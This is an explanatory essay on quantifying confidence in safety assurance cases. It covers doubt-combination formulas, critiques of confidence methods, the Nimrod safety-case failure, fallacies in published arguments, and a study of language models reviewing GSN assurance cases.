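Suppose two teams test the detector in two cities, and either report alone would leave the reviewer with 5% doubt about the claim. If the reports could mislead only for unrelated reasons, the chance that both mislead is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this calculation the product of doubts.

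Now suppose that both teams labelled their images from the same instructions, and that four of the five percentage points of doubt about each report concern those instructions, which may leave out scooter riders. If the instructions are wrong, so are both reports. The combined doubt is then 4%, plus a tiny chance that the instructions are right and both reports are wrong for other reasons, for a total of about 4.01%. More reports based on the same instructions couldn't bring the doubt below 4%, but spending an afternoon rereading the instructions might.

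The confidence figures for two reports can also both include the reviewer's starting belief. If the reviewer was already 90% confident before reading either, a report that raises this to 95% only halves the doubt. By Bayes' rule, a second independent report of the same strength raises confidence to about 97.6%. Multiplying the two 5% doubts gives a doubt of 0.25%, or 99.75% confidence, which is too high because it counts the initial 90% twice.

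Bloomfield and Rushby give an example about a program that must contain no unreachable code. Testing justifies 95% confidence, and static analysis, an automatic inspection of the program, justifies 90%. The product of doubts gives 99.5% for the two together. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse, and get 89.5%. This is too low, because testing alone justifies 95% even if the methods overlap completely. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for overlapping evidence gives 95% for complete overlap, and a cautious reviewer should probably use it whenever independence is in doubt.

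Other claims have to be true together. The five-node case needs both a low rate of misses on the test images and a test set that resembles the streets. If the reviewer has a 5% doubt about each claim, the doubt about the pair can be as high as 10%. Adding doubts is safe however the claims depend on each other, but it leaves a case with 20 such claims with no guaranteed confidence. Even if the claims are independent, confidence is only 36%. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these calculations but no longer do so for general use, because the result for the top claim is always very low and barely depends on the argument's content.

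### How a small doubt dominates the risk

The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, raised this problem in the early 1990s. The reactor's shutdown software had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup, and the regulators accepted the software on that basis. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that people at the time reasoned roughly that, since they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as the true figure. The paper examines when such reasoning is valid.

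Let y be the claimed failure rate and x the doubt about the claim. With probability 1 − x, the true rate is at most y. Otherwise nothing is known about it, and the cautious assumption is that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

For a reviewer who is 95% sure that the detector misses at most one encounter in 1,000, this is

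0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005 ≈ 0.051,

or 51 times the error limit. (The 95% here is a degree of belief, which a test passed at 95% confidence doesn't provide by itself.) Almost all of the 0.051 comes from the doubt. If the carmaker improved its claim to one miss in a million and the reviewer remained 95% sure, the bound would still be 0.05. To treat one in 1,000 as certain, Bishop and colleagues calculate, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in a rate of one in 10,000.

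The bound is an average over two very different cases. Under the worst-case assumptions, a system with 40,000 encounters a year has a 95% chance of about 40 misses and a 5% chance of 40,000. The bound is therefore about 2,040 misses a year, although neither case would produce that number.

A detector that misses everybody is hard to believe in, and fairly weak knowledge is enough to rule it out:

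| What the reviewer also knows | Bound on the chance of a miss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.051 |
| Ten encounters without a miss | 0.0028 |
| 100 encounters without a miss | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 encounters without a miss | 0.0010 |
| Even if the claim is false, the detector misses at most one in 100 | 0.0015 |

In the rows with encounters, certain failure is no longer possible, so they use a formula from Bishop and colleagues to find the most damaging failure rate that remains. The bound approaches 0.001 but can't fall below it, because the reviewer has made no claim about lower rates. An expert who thinks a program might have no faults at all can reach a lower bound, but that option isn't available for a learned component.

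These encounters must also be representative, and someone must judge correctly whether the detector missed anybody. If the 5% doubt is about the labelling instructions, a hundred more encounters judged by the same instructions won't reduce it. The table applies only if the new evidence doesn't depend on the assumption the reviewer doubts.

The last row uses the version from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), which replaces certain failure with a less extreme worst case. In their example, assessors are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and sure that it fails at most once in 1,000 even if they are wrong. The bound is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed rate. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that carefully assessed systems can be much less safe than claimed, and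 suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. For ML components, hardly anyone has the records to calculate these numbers yet, so the reviewer has to estimate them by judgement.

### Ways of writing confidence down

The simplest way to record confidence is in words, in a separate argument attached to the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues' templates for the defence laboratory include a pattern for this. A claim starts with some level of confidence, perhaps from a statistical test. The author lists reasons for doubting it, evaluates them, and restates the claim with the confidence that remains. A side claim must justify the rule for combining the doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues describe that rule as a research topic, and in many cases the final level of confidence is just the word "adequate".

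A Bayesian network expresses doubts as probabilities. It is a diagram of uncertain facts, with an arrow wherever one affects another and a table of probabilities for each fact. For the two city tests, the labelling instructions would be one node with arrows to both reports, and the network would calculate the combined doubt of 4.01%. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance include doubts about the data, the model's robustness and the adequacy of testing in their network for the self-parking car. However, somebody has to supply all the probabilities, including some for combinations that nobody has observed.

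A reviewer may give a claim a probability of 50% because the evidence is evenly balanced or because there isn't any, and the number alone doesn't show which. Dempster-Shafer theory separates the two cases by letting the reviewer leave part of the total uncommitted. For example, the reviewer may assign 0.7 to "the claim is true" and 0.1 to "the claim is false", and leave 0.2 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is then 0.7, and its plausibility, meaning everything not committed against it, is 0.9.

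Subjective logic stores the same three numbers as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and adds a base rate, which is the probability to assume without evidence. It also gives a rule for deriving them from counts. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones,

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

The 2 is the usual choice for a question with two answers. The expected probability is the belief plus the base rate, usually 0.5, times the uncertainty. Suppose the carmaker tests its detector on wheelchair users in two places:

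| Test | Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| High street | 89 | 9 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Both together | 97 | 9 | 0.898 | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.907 |

Both tests give 90%, but the car park needs more testing and the high street needs a better detector. The last row combines the two by adding their counts, an operation called cumulative fusion, which is valid only for independent evidence. If an engineer accidentally fused the high-street result with a copy of itself, the uncertainty would fall from 0.02 to 0.01 even though there was no new evidence.

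These opinions concern whether the detector will find the next wheelchair user. The claim in an assurance case is usually that the miss rate is below a limit. Nine misses in 98 encounters on the high street effectively rule out a miss rate of one in 1,000, so belief in that claim should be close to zero instead of 0.89. The two beliefs are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1.

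### Attempts to break the methods

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. The usual evidence for a method was a single example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and the third had one that didn't suit the purpose.

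In one argument, a system is safe because its engineers have dealt with each of its hazards. The method, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, produces a score for how well the evidence supports the top claim:

| Version of the argument | Score |
|---|---|
| 21 hazards, with reasonable evidence for each | 0.801 |
| The same, but the evidence for one hazard is discredited | 0.765 |
| The same, but with 19 of the other hazards described as one | 0.079 |

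The second row is alarming because one uncontrolled hazard can be enough to kill somebody, but it hardly changes the score. The second and third rows have the same system and evidence and differ only in how hazards are counted, yet the method accepts one argument and rejects the other.

Another method took as an input the confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards. Raising that input from 0.1% to 99.9% raised the calculated confidence in safety only from 86% to 90%. A third method gave full marks to a hazard log that two incompetent engineers had written and checked, because it assessed whether the engineers were independent and whether records of their competence existed, but not what those records showed.

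Graydon and Holloway anticipated some replies. A defender could say that such cases are rare and that the methods work well on average, but nobody had supplied the experiments or historical studies needed to show this. A defender could also say that some number is better than none, but they answer that a number of unknown quality may be worse than a judgement in words, because readers trust the number more. They don't reject the underlying mathematics, but they conclude that nobody should base a decision to release a critical system on these methods without much better evidence that the results are trustworthy.

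Bloomfield and Rushby defend the use of numbers by noting that people understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways during the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also concede that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk figures that left out much of what worried their engineers.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby say that their own method is not affected by Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. The method is part of Assurance 2.0, their approach to building and reviewing assurance cases. Reviewers first check the logic, asking whether each claim would follow if everything beneath it were true. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons for doubting a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. They calculate confidence only for arguments that survive both stages.

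A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that its support is inadequate. For each one, the developers must either defeat it in turn, with further argument or evidence, or accept it as a residual doubt and show that the risk it poses is negligible. The carmaker's record might look like this:

| Defeater | Kind | Resolution |
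|---|---|---|
| The labels leave out scooter riders | Undercutting | New instructions, new labels and a repeated test |
| Some test images come from drives used in training | Undercutting | A comparison of dates and places found none |
| The car hit a dummy in a dark coat on the test track | Rebutting | None yet, so the claim can't stand |
| Lens coatings may age faster than in the laboratory | Undercutting | Residual doubt, with a monthly check of returned cars |

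Developers should stop working on an assurance argument when they judge that no credible new information would change the decision it supports. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an argument indefeasible. Developers should count residual doubts as well as describe them, because a few minor warnings from an analysis tool may be harmless when several hundred are not.

Reviewers also ask how well each piece of evidence discriminates between a true claim and a false one. One measure is the logarithm of

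P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false).

In the earlier example of good and poor detectors, the ratio for a passed test is 19 if the developers used the test set once, but only about 1.2 if they adjusted the detector against it.

When an argument divides the possible situations into separate cases, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in each case, weighted by risk. In their example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, a second alone for 30% and everything else for 10%. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three cases gives 90.5% overall. Describing several hazards as one doesn't change this average, provided the weights add up, so it avoids the drop from 0.765 to 0.079.

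On its own, the average can still hide a single uncontrolled hazard. With 21 equally weighted hazards, 20 at 80% confidence and one at 5%, it gives 76%, almost the same as the method that Graydon and Holloway criticised. Assurance 2.0 relies on the order of work to prevent this. Discredited evidence is a defeater, so reviewers should reject the argument before anyone calculates an average. The average therefore can't replace the review, and slides from NCC Group (2024), which now owns Adelard, describe its purpose as exploring trade-offs, not delivering a verdict.

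A reviewer can check that every defeater in the carmaker's record has a resolution, but not that the record is complete, because everyone may have missed some defeaters. Under the same conservative bound, a reviewer who sees a 5% chance of a serious unlisted defeater has a 5% doubt about the top claim, however well the developers resolved the listed ones.

### Updating confidence on the road

Some of those unlisted defeaters will show up in service. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose to change the confidence in a claim automatically as a system operates. Their test system is a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks, in a driving simulator. Each claim in the argument has a subjective-logic opinion, and safety performance indicators supply new evidence in three steps:

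1. A monitor looks at ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.
2. The counts of good and bad frames become an opinion about the indicator, by the same formula as for the wheelchair users.
3. The method fuses this opinion with the opinion about the claim. It then moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator.

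The second part of step 3 deliberately departs from Bayes' rule. Suppose the claim starts with the high-street opinion, a belief of 0.89, and three of the next ten frames are violations. Fusion alone would lower the belief to 0.87. The indicator's disbelief is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25, and if the penalty moves that share of the fused belief, 0.65 remains. Herd and colleagues want this asymmetry because a violation calls for prompt action, while a stretch of road without violations is only weak evidence.

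In the simulations, the method behaved as intended. When cones hid one another and the detector missed several, belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. In a scenario without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A short drive at night left more uncertainty because it produced few observations. The published results are plots of a handful of scenarios and don't test whether lower belief predicts more failures later.

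The opinion about the claim has the weakness described earlier. Herd and colleagues derive a belief of 0.956 in a claim about the model's performance from a test in which the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. If the requirement were to find 99% of cones, the same test would show that the claim is false.

Belief in the cone detector can also rise too easily, because the monitor counts a frame without any cones as a success. In the invented example, 24 clean windows, or 24 seconds at ten frames a second, would restore the belief to 0.89. Herd and colleagues assume that successive windows are independent, although they may show the same cones, and list this assumption as one to improve. A real car would also lack the simulator's record of where the cones are.

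Herd and colleagues suggest that fleet operators and safety managers respond to a drop in confidence with measures such as extra human oversight, and that engineering teams respond by collecting new data or retraining. These uses only require the confidence value to fall when something is wrong. Treating it as the probability that the safety claim is true would require the kind of validation that Graydon and Holloway found missing ten years earlier.

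## Studies of whether assurance cases work

Assurance cases themselves need validation too: does writing one lead people to make better decisions about a system? The most direct way to find out would be to compare teams that wrote a case with similar teams that didn't. Other kinds of study can answer parts of the question:

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | How one case failed | How often cases fail, and how often they prevent accidents |
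| Analysis of published cases | Which flaws the arguments contain | Whether the flaws made any system less safe |
| Interviews, surveys and testimony | How people say they build and review cases | Whether their methods work |
| Controlled experiment | Whether a change of method changes the result | Whether the same would happen on a real project |

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an official inquiry, and the government published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009. The report's executive summary, available as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Engineers had introduced the design flaws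 that led to this in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

The safety case was the best opportunity to find them. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. It produced a large amount of paperwork to support the claim that the aircraft was safe.

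BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The duct fire, hazard H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately withheld how many hazards were still open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader afterwards said the team had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

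Haddon-Cave attributes much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That service record is weak evidence of safety. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor who knew only that there had been 30 years without such a fire would put the chance of one in the next five years at about one in seven. Even this is optimistic, because the first 20 or so of those years came before the refuelling modification of 1989. The duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the team was still working on the safety case.

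Haddon-Cave concludes that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident. If he is right, the method could have worked, but the ministry and its contractors used it badly. The inquiry can't fully separate flaws in the method from poor use of it, since the ministry was also going through years of cuts and reorganisation. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a goal of cutting the logistics organisation's output costs by 20% by 2005/06. People working under that pressure might have filled in a checklist just as carelessly.

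An inquiry of this kind also can't show how often safety cases succeed, because nobody investigates when a safety case prevents an accident, for example by leading engineers to move a hot duct away from a fuel pipe.

### Fallacies in published arguments

Researchers can study safety cases without waiting for an accident by reading the arguments. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in three published examples. Two of them read each argument separately and then agreed on which of their objections were justified:

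| Argument | Pages reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft over Europe | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| A store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One safety case for the whole of European airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The most common fallacy in the first argument was supporting a claim with something irrelevant. For example, one claim was that there was direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of the four supporting statements said only that somebody had specified parts of the training. Fifteen of the 29 fallacies were repetitions of a single inference, so the total overstates the number of separate problems.

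In the third argument, both reviewers objected to the inference that the whole is safe if each region is safe. Nobody had considered what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

The small overlap between the reviewers' lists suggests that they missed some fallacies. In the third argument, B found four of the ten fallacies that A found, or 40%. If B's list of eight contains 40% of all the fallacies there, the total would be about 20, six of which neither reviewer noticed. The true number could well be higher, because both reviewers are likely to spot the obvious fallacies, but with counts this small it could also be lower.

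These results are little evidence of whether the airspace or the waste store was safe, which Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to judge. They chose arguments that people without specialist knowledge could follow, and both airspace documents were preliminary. Flaws in an argument do not show that the system is unsafe, and even a faultless argument can start from a false statement about the system.

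Greenwell and colleagues went on to compile a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. They left out wishful thinking because it is very unlikely to appear explicitly in a safety argument, and they assumed that authors don't deliberately deceive. Both choices are reasonable for a guide to reading documents, but they exclude much of what went wrong with the Nimrod. Nobody would write in an argument diagram, for example, that H73 can't matter because the aircraft has flown for 30 years. More recently, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classified the doubts that arise about real cases.

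### How people build and review cases

Researchers have to ask the people involved to find out what happens outside the document, and inquiries have collected a good deal of such testimony. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases written by outside consultants who may never have seen the type of aircraft involved. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the Nimrod case, and very few people there knew it existed.

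Witnesses had told Lord Cullen much the same about railways during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash. A senior railway inspector called the use of consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Another witness said that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what people were actually doing. Cullen also heard from executives who had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were.

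Haddon-Cave also lists traps identified by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "apologetic" safety case, whose authors explain away an awkward fact because they can't afford to redesign the product. Another is a shortage of people who can challenge an argument as well as write one. British regulators have adopted some of this material. The Military Aviation Authority's manual *MASSC Issue 3* has a chapter on such pitfalls, and the nuclear regulator ONR lists common problems in a guide for its inspectors.

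Assurance cases can also be hard to review. A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). Reviewers may have to find the argument in these documents before they can assess it, and some end up commenting mainly on the presentation. They also usually know the system less well than its developers, who may leave out explanations they find obvious.

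Testimony to inquiries comes mostly from people connected with a failure, so it can't show how common the problems are. Accounts from ML teams have a different bias. The developers of SMIRK, for example, reported on a case they had finished and chosen to publish. A survey of normal practice would have to include teams that gave up on their case and teams whose lawyers would not let them publish it.

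### What a trial would have to measure

None of these studies compares people who used a method with people who didn't. Greenwell and colleagues planned a series of controlled trials to make this comparison for their list of fallacies. Students and professional engineers would read a set of safety arguments and mark the faulty ones, some with the list and some without it.

Such a trial needs many reviewers. Suppose that reviewers without the list notice 40% of the planted flaws and reviewers with it notice 60%. If each reviewer judged only one flaw, the trial would need about 94 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Giving each reviewer ten flaws reduces that number, but not tenfold, because one person's answers are not independent. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the trial would still need about 27 people in each group.

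The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who marks every argument as faulty finds all the flaws. The same design could test whether GSN diagrams help, by giving half the reviewers the same argument in ordinary prose.

Even a clear result would concern only the detection of flaws. To learn whether cases improve decisions, researchers could give several teams the same detector with a hidden defect, and have half write an assurance case and half complete a checklist. They would count how many teams in each group approved the detector. This would be expensive, since a team might need weeks to write a serious case.

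### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. Someone writing a case starts with the claim that a system is safe and then has to find support for it, whereas an engineer doing a hazard analysis starts by asking how the system could hurt somebody. If a carmaker has 20 test reports and one of them is worrying, a writer looking for support could cite only the other 19 without writing anything false.

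Haddon-Cave made a similar criticism when he called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". He gave the same warning about GSN, because the diagram starts with the conclusion at the top. But the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" came from its years of flying, not from the safety case. The safety case failed to correct that belief and then made it look as if it had been checked.

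One reply to Leveson is that an independent reviewer can look for what the author overlooked. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, which shows that the title alone guarantees little. A reviewer who approves every case gives no information about any of them. Independent review is useful only if the reviewer can refuse approval and has time to read the reports before deciding.

Another reply is to make authors record the evidence against their claim, as Assurance 2.0 does with defeaters. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", and agreed with Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they still need to act. This should help with doubts that nobody would otherwise write down. It might not have saved the Nimrod, because H73 was already on the list of hazards. Somebody must also be responsible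 for blocking approval while such an entry is open.

Defenders of assurance cases also argue that an inspector with a checklist can tick boxes out of habit too, and that no controlled trials support checklist regulation either. Aviation's good safety record without safety cases doesn't settle which approach is better, because aviation differs from oil platforms and railways in many other ways.

Comparing one industry before and after it adopted safety cases is also misleading because governments tend to require them just after a disaster. Suppose an industry has disasters at random, one every 20 years on average. Even if safety cases have no effect, the industry has a 61% chance of going ten years without another disaster after adopting them, and many people would credit the new rules.

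Leveson's objection is plausible, and the Nimrod case fits it well, but one example can't show that a different form of regulation would have done better. Haddon-Cave, who had studied a very bad safety case closely, wanted the ministry to keep using them. In 2017 he still called them "invaluable", provided that they are short and that the people who operate the equipment help to write them. His judgement deserves some weight, though he had no comparison to base it on either.

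### Language models as reviewers

Software might help if human reviewers are scarce and miss things. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) proposed this in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, because manual review requires expensive expertise. Yu and colleagues have since tested four language models as reviewers on four published GSN cases, covering a lane-keeping system, the part of a self-driving car that predicts other vehicles' paths, a painkiller pump and a messaging server.

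Each model reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard. These ask whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure obeys the rules of the notation, whether the wording is complete and clear, and whether the support is convincing. The researchers tried three kinds of instructions and repeated everything five times, which gave 960 reviews. One of them then rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The averages were:

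| Model | Plain instructions | Step-by-step instructions | Steps and a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Better instructions made more difference than a better model, but the reviews still contained errors. In the pump's assurance case, two different goals were labelled G3 and only one of them lacked support, but Gemini reported that both lacked support. All four models sometimes missed duplicated labels or unsupported goals, and sometimes invented things, such as elements that were not in the diagram.

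The models also scored the cases, and their scores hardly agreed. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found values from −0.16 to 0.15. These values overstate the disagreement, because the measure treats scores of 2 and 3 as just as different as scores of 1 and 5, and the models' averages all lay between 2.5 and 3.75. Still, a carmaker with one model's score would know little about what another model would give.

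The ratings in the table are one researcher's judgments of how good the reviews were. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they could not calculate what share the models found. They also did not compare the models with human reviewers. A study could fix both problems by planting known flaws in the cases, as in the trial of human reviewers, and giving the same cases to people.

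The models were most useful for checking form. With step-by-step instructions, DeepSeek-R1's reviews scored 1.55 for usefulness on the rules of the notation, but 2.7 on whether the support was convincing. An ordinary program can check form without a language model. It can confirm that every goal has support, that no two goals have the same label and that the links contain no loop, and it will give the same answer every time.

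Judging whether evidence is sufficient is a different task. If the carmaker cites its test of 1,000 encounters without a miss, the diagram can be complete and correctly drawn even though the test is too short to support the error limit. To notice this, a reviewer has to open the test report and find the number of encounters. The reviewer also needs the data to check whether the encounters were independent and resembled city traffic.

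The models in the experiment were given only the text of the diagrams, and some flagged the documents mentioned there as a problem because they had not been given them. DeepSeek-R1's output on the self-driving case included the objection that two goals relied on the same test logs, which might not be comprehensive enough to support both. The objection is sensible, but it could be raised about almost any logs, and only someone who reads them can resolve it. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Newer ones may well miss fewer duplicated labels, but they would still need the logs to resolve an objection like this.
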